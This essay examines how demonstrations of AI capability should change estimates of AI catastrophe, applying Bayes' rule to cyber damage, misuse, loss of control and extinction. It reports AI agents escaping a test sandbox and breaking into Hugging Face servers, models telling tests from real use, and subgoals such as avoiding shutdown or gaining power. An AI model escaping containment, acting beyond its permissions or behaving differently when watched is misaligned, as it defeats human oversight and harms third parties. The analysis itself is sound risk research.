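# How far demonstrations of AI capability should change how seriously we take AI catastrophe

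## What is feared, what has been demonstrated, and the gap between them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI systems will cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. Researchers, company heads and governments disagree about how large that chance is, and since no such catastrophe has happened, they must rely on indirect evidence. One kind is the demonstration, a concrete, checkable case of an AI system doing something that matters for a feared outcome. Examples include an AI system finding a serious, previously unknown flaw in software that millions of people use, or breaking into a company's servers.

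Demonstrations have not settled how seriously to take AI catastrophe, as reactions to Claude Mythos Preview show. Anthropic, an AI company, announced the model in April 2026. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public and gave access to roughly 50 organisations. The columnist Thomas Friedman worried that children could blow up the power grid by accident. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, saw no need to panic yet. The test had run with one of the usual protections switched off, so he considered it a proof of concept rather than an immediate threat.

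In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one) got out of a test at OpenAI, reached the internet without permission and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reasoned from the break-in that a more capable swarm of agents could seize computers across the internet within six to twelve months, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had "zero concerns" about the same event.

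Expertise does not explain the split. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both deeply worried. CBS News (2026) headlined Bengio's view *"We're racing towards huge dangers"*. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the probability of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, an estimate cited in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), who is sceptical of such scenarios. The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

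These people are not all answering the same question, though. Christiano was talking about control and Alexander about everybody dying. Marcus thinks extinction by 2030 is a fantasy, but that AI is already doing harm.

### Four fears

Large-scale cyber damage means attacks on computers that stop services a whole society relies on, such as power, water, transport or payments. Attackers would need working methods against widely used software, enough machines that share the weakness, and damage that takes longer to repair than people can manage without the services. They would not need a superhuman AI. US officials' concerns are roughly of this kind. *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, 2026) reviews assessments by the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security and reports that they describe AI as magnifying existing threats and do not mention extinction. Many organisations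 already depend on the same software, and in 2024 one security firm's faulty update, with no attacker involved, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*).

Mass-casualty misuse means a person or group using AI to kill very large numbers of people, in most scenarios with a disease. For an attack using disease to succeed, someone has to want to carry it out, the AI system has to give them help they could not have got elsewhere, the laboratory work and the release have to succeed, and doctors and governments have to fail to contain the outbreak. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) noted that the research organisation RAND has described such an attack with an engineered pathogen, but with humans overseeing it and carrying it out. On nuclear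 war, RAND concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the weapons to be used, because command systems have safeguards, but warned that this could change if AI becomes part of the decision-making chain.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them when nobody can stop or correct them any longer. The systems would have to be able to keep running beyond their owners' reach and, separately, have a tendency to do so.

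Extinction means that every human being dies. It differs in kind from the other three, since it names an outcome and leaves the mechanism open: misuse might lead there, or loss of control. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, keep cause and severity apart for this reason. On their scale a catastrophic risk, in a narrower sense than the one above, affects about a tenth of the world's population but permits recovery, while an existential risk permits none. (Their existential category also includes futures in which people survive under permanent domination, so an "existential risk" estimate is not always an estimate of extinction.)

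People live in scattered places and varied circumstances, and some would adapt even to a very bad disaster. An argument for extinction therefore has to explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, objects more sharply that even if machines had both superintelligence and a motive, someone would still have to explain how these would lead to the death of the whole species. Marcus has never seen this done with sophistication. The "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, at least attempts an explanation, in which engineered diseases kill nearly everyone before drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines. The story helps show what the claim involves, but it is not evidence that the steps would succeed.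 Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety and whose warnings set off much of the autumn's debate, has conceded that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey".

### From a flaw to a catastrophe

Software is a list of instructions, and a security flaw is a place where those instructions allow something the programmers didn't intend. Suppose a company makes parcel lockers that open when a customer types the right code, but its programmers forgot about power cuts. For a minute after the power returns, the lockers have no codes in memory and open if someone enters a blank code.

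Until the company learns of this flaw, it is a zero-day, meaning a flaw that has no fix yet because those who could fix it do not know about it. (The makers have had zero days to work on it.) An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to make a system do what an attacker wants. For the lockers, this would be a dependable way to open a full locker in the street at a time the thief chooses. A thief who has only noticed the flaw does not have an exploit, because he still has to arrange the power cut.

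Six steps lead from a flaw of this kind to a catastrophe. Discovering a zero-day establishes only the first, or the first two if the discovery includes a working exploit.

1. Find the flaw. The evidence here can be very good, since the software's makers can look at the reported flaw and confirm it.
2. Make it usable. A working exploit shows this, under the conditions of the test. Marcus's objection to the Mythos announcement belongs at this step: an exploit that works with a protection switched off may fail with the protection on.
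3. Reach targets. A trick for one make of locker opens no others. The internet likewise runs on many different networks and technologies, which is why Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify called a takeover of all of it nearly impossible, in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security firm, replied in effect that nobody needs all of it: breaking into a few widely used software suppliers would have global effects.
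4. Get past defenders. Companies watch their networks, and AI attackers have a weakness of their own. An ordinary botnet (a network of hijacked machines under one attacker's command) runs almost free on its victims' devices, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs a model and a lot of computing. If the model is a commercial one, its owner can spot the activity and cut it off. If attackers run an open model themselves, they pay for the computing.
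5. Do damage. Getting into a hospital's email is a long way from stopping its ventilators. An intruder has to reach the systems that matter and know how to break them.
6. Spread faster than recovery. The makers of the lockers will send out a correction once parcels go missing, and the thief's trick dies wherever it arrives. Large technology firms can repair their systems quickly; schools, hospitals and water works may take years, Ortutay reports, so the race can have different winners in different places.

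Much of the quarrel over Amodei's warning is about steps three to six. Greg Notch of the security company Expel objected that one can assert endless science-fiction plots "if you don't have to show your predicates". His demand is fair, and Amodei gave few specifics, but a missing argument does not show that the missing steps are hard. The steps are also related, because an AI system that reads unfamiliar code well, makes plans and persists after failure will tend to be better at several of them. There is already evidence that models can go beyond the first two. In December, the British government's AI Security Institute described a test in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) in which models, with their safeguards disabled, had to find and exploit their own way through a simulated company network with no planted weakness. Two of them succeeded. Anyone who was unmoved in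 April because finding flaws is only the beginning now has a somewhat weaker reason, at least for a single network.

Even all six steps together lead only to the first fear. Sienicki and Sienicki trace a route from there to extinction in which effective intervention fails, civilisation collapses, and whatever people had preserved for rebuilding also fails. They argue that each of these transitions needs its own evidence.

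### Why loss of control needs a further premise

An AI system's capability is what it can do when directed to do it, and its propensity is what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. An engineer who designed a set of parcel lockers could probably open every one of them, but customers don't worry about this because they consider how the engineer is likely to behave as well as what the engineer can do.

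For cyber damage and mass-casualty misuse, the bad intention can come from a human, and people with such intentions undoubtedly exist. Criminals and groups with links to states already use AI tools in their cyber operations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). A model that refuses to help them provides some protection, but Anthropic has seen malicious users switch to open models after running into its safeguards. So a demonstration of capability, combined with what we already know about people, gives considerable support to the first fear.

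In the loss-of-control case, nobody asks for the harm. The AI system itself has to come up with the harmful course of action, and no list of flaws it has found, however long, shows that it would. The argument therefore needs another premise. Hinton's is that AI systems "may derive subgoals" that lead them to want to be rid of people (quoted in Ma 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). When a system plans how to reach a goal it has been given, certain intermediate aims would help with almost any goal, including getting more computing power, having more freedom to act and not being switched off. A good enough planner may therefore adopt those aims without being told to, and people may be in the way. This requires neither hatred nor consciousness. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this as a possible mechanism but caution that whether it happens depends on the particular system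 and the limits around it, and that it does not follow that every capable AI will seek power.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it can be to tell the two properties apart. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun said, and blamed leaky sandboxes (the isolated computer environments meant to contain a program under test). Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents communicated with one another because their training had rewarded it. On this reading, the episode combined strong capability with weak containment. LeCun and Misra may well be right about the cause, but a system that pursues its assigned goal by breaking into somebody else's servers is also close to what Hinton describes, so the fact that it was only following its goal is less reassuring than it sounds. However, the agents were taking a hacking test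 with their safety classifiers (filters against dangerous behaviour) turned off, which makes them a poor sample of agents in general.

People also disagree about whether AI systems are capable of escaping human control, and that disagreement is easier to check. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, imagines a system that rents computing from an outside supplier and covers its own costs, so that no owner can unplug it. John Thickstun, who studies the control of AI models at Cornell University, thinks this is unrealistic for now because the most capable models need huge data centres to run, and few places could host an escaped copy. Thickstun would take the fear more seriously given evidence that models can replicate themselves on other systems. Such evidence would answer Thickstun's doubt about ability, but if a tester had ordered the copying,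 it would not show whether models are inclined to copy themselves unprompted.

The evidence therefore becomes more indirect from the first fear to the fourth. When a model finds a zero-day in real software, it completes a real step of a cyberattack. Nobody can run the true experiment for mass-casualty misuse, so researchers rely on proxies. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons, which is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models could give such help. For loss of control, researchers have to measure a tendency, and good behaviour under test is weaker evidence than it was because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. There is no partial case of extinction to observe, since even a disaster that killed a billion people would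 leave open whether the rest could survive.

Indirect evidence is a poor reason for confidence in either direction. We would see no direct sign of extinction beforehand whether the danger were large or negligible. Governments face a practical form of this difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to the harm.

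## How much a demonstration should change a probability

Suppose someone puts the chance of large-scale cyber damage from AI over the next ten years at 5%, and then a company announces that its model has found a serious zero-day in widely used software. How much the 5% should change depends on how likely such an announcement was if the damage is coming, and how likely it was if it isn't. If the announcement would probably have come in either case, it is weak evidence, however impressive it looks.

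Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines these numbers, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 5% means 5 chances for and 95 against, or odds of 1 to 19. The rule is then:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a / (a + b).

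### Two worked examples

Forecasters have put considered numbers on questions of this kind, but the ones here are invented and only show the mechanics.

Suppose the discovery was 90% likely if large-scale cyber damage is coming, since attackers would need the ability, and 30% likely if it isn't, since AI might learn to find flaws while defenders repair them in time. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises a 5% probability of such damage, or odds of 1 to 19, to odds of 3 to 19, or about 14%. If the company had tried and failed, the likelihoods would have been 10% and 70%. The ratio of one seventh would have lowered the odds to 1 to 133, or about 0.75%.

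The probability of extinction might start at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The discovery might have been 90% likely if extinction lies ahead and 80% likely if it doesn't. These figures are close because most people who reject the extinction story accept that AI will be good at reading code. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.125, which raises the probability from 1% to about 1.1%.

| Fear | Before | After a success | After a failure |
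|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyber damage | 5% | about 14% | about 0.75% |
| Extinction | 1% | about 1.1% | about 0.5% |

(The two rows have to belong to different people. The person in the top row thought the discovery 33% likely overall and the person in the bottom row about 80%, and nobody can consistently hold both views of one event.)

Much of the argument over a demonstration is about how likely the same result would be if the fear were wrong. When Marcus pointed out that the Mythos test had run with a protection switched off, he was in effect arguing that this likelihood was higher, because a less dangerous model could also have passed an easier test.

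### The limit on how far a probability can rise

Write C for the catastrophe and D for the demonstration. In its ordinary form, Bayes' rule is:

P(C given D) = P(C) × P(D given C) ÷ P(D)

P(D) is the overall probability the person gave the demonstration beforehand. In the cyber example, it is 5% × 90% + 95% × 30% = 33%. Since P(D given C) cannot be more than 1, the new probability cannot be more than the old one divided by P(D). A demonstration that someone thought 33% likely can therefore at most about triple their estimate (in the example, it multiplied the estimate by 2.7), and one they thought 80% likely can raise it by at most a quarter.

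The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applies the same limit to a person's future opinions. A person should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

This explains why the people who talk most about AI danger can be the least moved by a new demonstration. Someone who was 95% sure that models would be finding zero-days by now can raise the probability of any of the four fears by at most about a twentieth of its previous value. A sceptic who thought this only 10% likely could raise it as much as tenfold, but being surprised doesn't by itself justify a large rise. If the sceptic doubts extinction because of what would have to happen long after any hacking, the likelihood ratio for extinction may still be close to one. The right response is then to admit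 having been wrong about hacking and change the probability of extinction very little.

The arithmetic of updating on a demonstration is easy to get wrong. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, imagines two people watching an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first had put existential risk from AI at 10% and the chance of such an attack at 80%, and raises the risk to 10.2%. The second had put the risk at one in a million and the chance of an attack at 1%, and raises the risk to one in a thousand. Hickman calls the second change tenfold, but it is thousandfold, and seeing an event that had a 1% chance can raise a probability at most a hundredfold, here to one in ten thousand. A sceptic who did move to one in a thousand would show that one in a million was never a considered estimate.

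Someone with a very low estimate should think it very unlikely that they will ever raise it by a large factor. Carlsmith uses the example of the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million for existential catastrophe from AI systems beyond human control. (Thorstad later called it too generous, and doubts that estimating this risk makes methodological sense.) Someone who starts there and moves to 1% after seeing an impressive new model has raised their estimate 50,000-fold. That is consistent only if they had thought the model's performance no more likely than one in 50,000, and hardly anybody who follows the field thinks that about the next model. The same limit applies to someone 99.99% sure of doom, who should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

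The same result follows from treating the probability of a catastrophe as the product of the probabilities of its necessary steps. For example, large-scale cyber damage might require three steps: AI systems learn to find serious flaws in major software (80%), attackers turn these flaws into working attacks on enough targets (50%), and the damage outlasts repair (10%). Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and their product is 4%. A demonstration that settles the first step raises its probability from 80% to 100% and the product from 4% to 5%, an increase by a factor of 1/0.8, which is the limit. The other two probabilities don't change because they were already conditional on the first step.

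The 50% and 10% estimates change only if the demonstration shows something beyond the fact that AI can find flaws. Perhaps it came years early, or cost a tenth of what people expected, or the same system also planned the attack. Suppose early arrival leads someone to raise the 50% to 60%, since defenders have had less time to prepare, and the 10% to 12%. The product is now 7.2%. That is above the limit for a discovery this person thought 80% likely to happen eventually, but they thought it, say, only 20% likely to happen so soon, and an event with a 20% chance can raise a probability at most fivefold, which leaves room for the increase. So evidence that progress is faster than expected can matter much more than the flaw itself.

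Carlsmith found an inconsistency in his own estimates by using a product of this kind. In 2021 he gave a 5% probability to existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and 65% to the arrival of the sort of advanced, goal-pursuing systems that could cause it. Dividing the first by the second implies that, once such systems existed, he should put the risk of catastrophe at about 8%. He realised that he would in fact be far more worried than that, and soon more than doubled his original estimate, although nothing very surprising had happened to justify the change.

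Carlsmith thinks something similar happens to many people who meet a new model. They expected it in the abstract, but it still shocks them because it has become vivid. Whether to trust the shock is a matter of judgement. A soldier at the front may understand what a casualty is better than a journalist with the correct figures, but someone with a fear of flying will overrate the chance of a crash once on board, and the calm estimate they made at home is better. Carlsmith leans towards trusting the later, closer view. He also warns against using the limit to protect an old mistake. He thinks people whose estimate last year was careless should say "oops" and pick a better one, even if they would have called the change nearly impossible at the time.

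### Evidence has to be able to point both ways

If a success would raise concern, a failure has to lower it. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on rationality and AI risk, named this *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and the derivation takes one line. The probability of a claim today must equal the average of what it will be after the evidence comes in, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(C) = P(C given D) × P(D) + P(C given not D) × P(not D)

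In the cyber example, the probability has a 33% chance of rising to 13.6% and a 67% chance of falling to 0.75%, which average out to the original 5%. A rational person can't expect a test to make them more worried on average.

Your probability should not change on average, but you may still be able to predict which way it will probably move. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of dying is 8%, and you can predict that it will probably rise to 10% in a mile, when you see no sign. Somebody who thinks advanced AI is likely and disaster is unlikely is in a similar position. They can reasonably expect to grow somewhat more worried as capable systems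 arrive, then less worried if nothing terrible follows. But the increase should be modest, since the missing sign in the boat example justifies a rise to 10%, not to 50%.

If catching a model misbehaving would raise one's fear of losing control, then not catching it must lower that fear at least slightly. Yudkowsky illustrates how people break this rule with a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee described trials in which a bad life proved the accused woman's guilt, but so did a good one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Arguments about loss of control can make the same mistake if they treat misbehaviour in a test as proof that a model is dangerous and good behaviour as proof that it noticed the test. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for being more concerned,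 but only theoretical arguments for being less concerned. Models do sometimes recognise tests, so it is legitimate to suspect that a well-behaved model has done so, but this suspicion can only weaken the evidence from good behaviour.

Some sceptics make the opposite mistake by treating each failed demonstration as proof that AI is hype, then taking any success as proof that the task was never a sign of danger.

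When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, how much less we should fear it depends on how likely it was predicted to be. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander gives an example from the war in Ukraine. Under one theory, each new type of Western weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, and under the other it has no chance. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely, then sees three new types of weapon arrive without a strike, should lower the probability of the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. So "they warned us last time and nothing happened" has almost no force against a warning that disaster had a small chance each time, though it has some against a warning that disaster was nearly certain.

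All of this assumes that people hear about the failures, but they usually hear only what somebody chose to report. Yudkowsky, in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), describes a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Somebody tosses it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, shows that the effect of this statement depends on how the reporter chose which tosses to mention. If the reporter had decided in advance to report those three tosses whatever they showed, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 89%. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and the probability falls to 6%.

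The effect on a demonstration can be just as large. Suppose the company in the cyber example ran five independent tests, each with the same 90% and 30% chances of success, and would have announced any success but kept quiet about failures. An announcement would then be practically certain if the fear is right and 83% likely if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, so the announcement raises a 5% probability only to about 6%. The more attempts the company makes, the closer the ratio gets to one. If the other four tests turned out to have failed, one success in five would be strong evidence against the fear.

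Companies have commercial reasons to publish successes, but people can select what to report without acting in bad faith. Newspapers cover the agent that broke into a server and leave out the thousands that did their work and stopped, and critics likewise collect blunders. Davis notes that consulting more people helps when one reporter is slanted, but not when they all have similar reasons to select in the same direction. It does help to know how the results were selected, including how many programs the model searched, how many of its reports were false alarms, and whether the testers said beforehand what they would publish.

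Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite error of dismissing every unwelcome fact because somebody selected it. A confirmed zero-day is a real vulnerability even if someone chose it for display. And someone who already knows their own side's best evidence has no reason to assume there is more, still unseen, that would cancel out what the other side has just produced.

### When it sounds ridiculous

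Many people never consider how likely an AI catastrophe is, because the idea of a computer program killing everyone sounds silly to them. This habit of judging a claim improbable because it clashes with how things normally go is called the absurdity heuristic, though it is more sensible than the name suggests.

In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander defends, up to a point, dismissing claims because they sound absurd. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, without doing any calculations. A reader objected that many true things once sounded absurd. Alexander replied that even with calculations he would still have been relying on absurdity. If he had shown that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would have been assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. If he had then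 checked Saudi building costs, he would have been assuming that they have no secret construction technology. Every argument eventually rests on a premise that people accept because the alternative is too silly to investigate.

Yudkowsky, whom Alexander quotes at length, argues that the heuristic should give way when we understand the underlying laws well enough to calculate (a helium balloon rises, however odd it looks), or when we have good abstract evidence. He argues that it also fails when the visible features of everyday life are changing quickly, as they do over any fifty years. In 1913 Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares in a company on the promise that it would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic. Yudkowsky thinks that people who called the future absurd over the last few centuries would have done better to say they didn't know.

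That last claim is too strong, or at least the examples don't establish it. We remember de Forest because he was right, and a fair count would also include all the perpetual-motion machines and miracle cures that sounded absurd and didn't work. Yudkowsky points out that nothing in the "absurd" twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, so judgements of absurdity that rest on a well-tested law are very reliable. But none of the four fears would break such a law, and they sound ridiculous mostly because they resemble films.

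Under Bayes' rule, how much "it sounds ridiculous" counts against a claim about the distant future depends on how often true claims of that kind sound ridiculous, compared with false ones. If true claims sound ridiculous half as often, the odds halve, and a 1% chance of extinction becomes about 0.5%. This is real evidence against the claim, but far from a refutation. Someone who started with a low probability because the idea sounded ridiculous would be counting the same evidence twice if they lowered it again for that reason.

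Alexander suggests two ways to check one's sense of the absurd. One is to keep a record of predictions. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing too much. The other is to ask why the claim reached you at all. Nobody needs to investigate whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, but when a government says it will spend $500 billion on a strange building, a sceptic should explain why it would do that if the idea is hopeless. His own explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac whom people are afraid to contradict. Likewise, someone who dismisses loss of control has to explain why so many distinguished computer scientists fear it. Explanations may well exist, but Alexander admits that reasoning about why people believe things is uncomfortably close to a kind of argument he hates. He also has a stake in how readers treat ideas that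 sound absurd, because his own estimate of extinction risk is high.

Demonstrations can also show people how far to trust their own sense of what is ridiculous, which the worked examples leave out. Anyone who thought it ridiculous that a program could break into a company by itself should, after a demonstration that one can, trust that sense a little less on related questions. They shouldn't discard it altogether, because they could be wrong about what AI can do and still be right about what it will tend to do.

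Sceptics also appeal to the maxim that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule gives it an exact meaning. A claim with a probability of one in a thousand needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a thousand to reach even odds. Such evidence would hardly ever turn up if the claim were false, but it doesn't have to be dramatic. A dull table of measurements could have a large ratio, while a spectacular hack may have a ratio near one for the claim that AI will cause extinction. Weaker results can also be strong evidence together. Ten independent results with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 1,024, but ten flaws that one model found in one month are far from independent.

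The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence leaves open which claims are extraordinary. Large-scale cyber damage has close precedents and extinction has none, so a single standard for "AI catastrophe" would demand too much evidence for the first or too little for the second. The maxim is also about belief, and people can reasonably take precautions against something they don't expect to happen, as they do when they fit smoke alarms.

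### Deciding before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues built the *International AI Safety Report* around this difference between believing and acting. Their "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. The dilemma is worse for risks from future capabilities, where researchers depend on modelling, laboratory studies and theory, than for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, where the report finds robust empirical evidence. Tests before release also do not reliably predict what a system will do once people are using it.

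*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, argues that sound policy can rest on prediction, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as on harms that have already happened. It notes that medicine can insist on randomised trials because its science is mature, while the science of testing AI is not. It also says governments should adopt policies that generate evidence, such as requiring companies to publish more and to report serious incidents.

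Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that putting a probability on existential risk from AI is worse than useless. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they go through the ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. Insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past events resemble losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones because they have a physical model that connects the two, but nobody has such a model for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters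 (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) was 0.38%.

A forecaster's record can't settle who is right, because in practice it doesn't reveal a habit of inflating small risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of everything, and another knows it too but never says less than 1%. The second exaggerates every risk below 1%, in some cases by a factor of thousands. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster came out ahead, one would have to compare on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

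titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, reaches a similar view by another road. Extrapolating from deaths that AI has caused so far would probably give a minute chance of extinction, but the answer would be about present technology, which is not what people fear.

Most of this criticism seems to me logically right, but it proves less than it first appears to. A reader replied under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. The essay says that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement of probability about an unprecedented future. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, makes the same point when she says that people who refuse to give numbers still use words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. She recalls that while commentators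 contradicted one another about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, the platform's forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. This is good evidence for forecasting, but there have been many past invasions to learn from, so it doesn't answer the objection about extinction.

The limit on updating is also less vulnerable to the criticism than the estimates are. Applying it requires knowing only how likely the demonstration seemed beforehand. That is a forecast of a milestone, a kind of forecast Narayanan and Kapoor accept because milestones happen often enough for forecasters to build a record. So even if nobody can say whether the chance of extinction is 5% or one in a million, one can say with some confidence that a widely expected demonstration should not have changed it much.

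### Resilience, restriction and small chances of vast loss

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should build resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. They recommend policies that would help under a wide range of views about AI, such as setting up early-warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders adopt AI. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands.

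The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's slow economic effects but not their calm about safety. He argued that AI's dangerous abilities can emerge without even its developers expecting them, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) set out what makes an intervention extraordinary. It restricts people based on anticipated harm, puts the burden on companies whose tools others might misuse instead of on the misusers, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by emergency decree. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs, particularly if a less restrictive measure would also reduce the risk.

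They argue that resilience is such a measure. Governments can pay for security testing of hospitals, schools and power grids, reward people who report flaws, and screen orders for synthetic biological material. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Nonproliferation, by contrast, depends on a single barrier. It has worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons because bombs require enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Maintaining the barrier would require increasingly intrusive controls. They also cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software because criminals would use it. The government gave up, and encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping. Their other example is automated tools that have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years.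 Defenders had the same tools, so security improved.

They concede that fifteen-year-olds could knock out major websites for a time in the early internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids may face real danger in the coming transition. They also concede that restricting access for a short time might help defenders prepare, and that governments have so far done little of the patient work that resilience requires.

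The case for resilience is strong for large-scale cyber damage, and a confirmed zero-day arguably strengthens it by showing defenders exactly where to spend money. The case is weaker for mass-casualty misuse, where a single failure of screening could kill very many people before any recovery began. For loss of control and extinction, the difficulty is that resilience assumes somebody is left in charge to do the recovering, which their 2025 essay partly admits. Some measures the essay favours, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and it grants that nonproliferation might be necessary if future AI is like that. The choice between resilience and nonproliferation therefore depends on how likely such systems are, which is close to the probability they say nobody can supply.

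The classic reply to anyone who wants stronger evidence is that a small probability of a vast loss can justify precautions now. This argument works well for ordinary stakes. Suppose a programme to protect power and water companies costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a $30 billion loss. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above about 6.7%. The programme isn't worth buying at 5% but clearly is at 14%, so the demonstration in the first worked example would change the decision. When the possible loss is a billion lives, the threshold is far lower. A one-in-a-thousand chance of that loss means a million expected deaths, so a measure that removed a tenth of the danger would save 100,000 lives on average.

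Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything one could give up in life. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, because it also prevents all future lives, then any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice, and the same would be true of every other scenario involving an infinite loss. The comparison is fair when somebody has made up a probability to go with enormous stakes, but less fair for a probability of 1%, since people insure their houses against smaller risks. As Narayanan and Kapoor recognise, a 1% chance of losing billions of lives would have drastic implications even without infinite losses, which is why they dispute the estimate rather than the practice of multiplying it by the size of the loss.

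Even if people agree on the probability of catastrophe, multiplying it by the size of the loss supports a precaution only if the precaution reduces the risk. If a restriction is as likely to lower the risk as to raise it, say by concentrating powerful systems in a few companies where a single failure would affect everyone, then the size of the possible loss gives no reason to choose it. It is also unclear how the calculation could account for the wrong a state does to people when it limits their freedom for reasons they can reasonably reject. Demonstrations also affect the result less than either side tends to assume. Few precautions against extinction would be justified at a probability of 1.1% but not at 1%, so anyone who finds the argument from vast loss convincing after a widely expected demonstration had nearly as good a reason to accept it beforehand.

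## AI that finds unknown flaws in real software

Anthropic published its technical evidence for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that took little human effort. The researchers put a program and its source code (the instructions as its programmers wrote them) on a computer cut off from the internet, and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and ended with either a report of a flaw or a statement that it had found none.

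The researchers ran many copies of the model at once, each on a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. They started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

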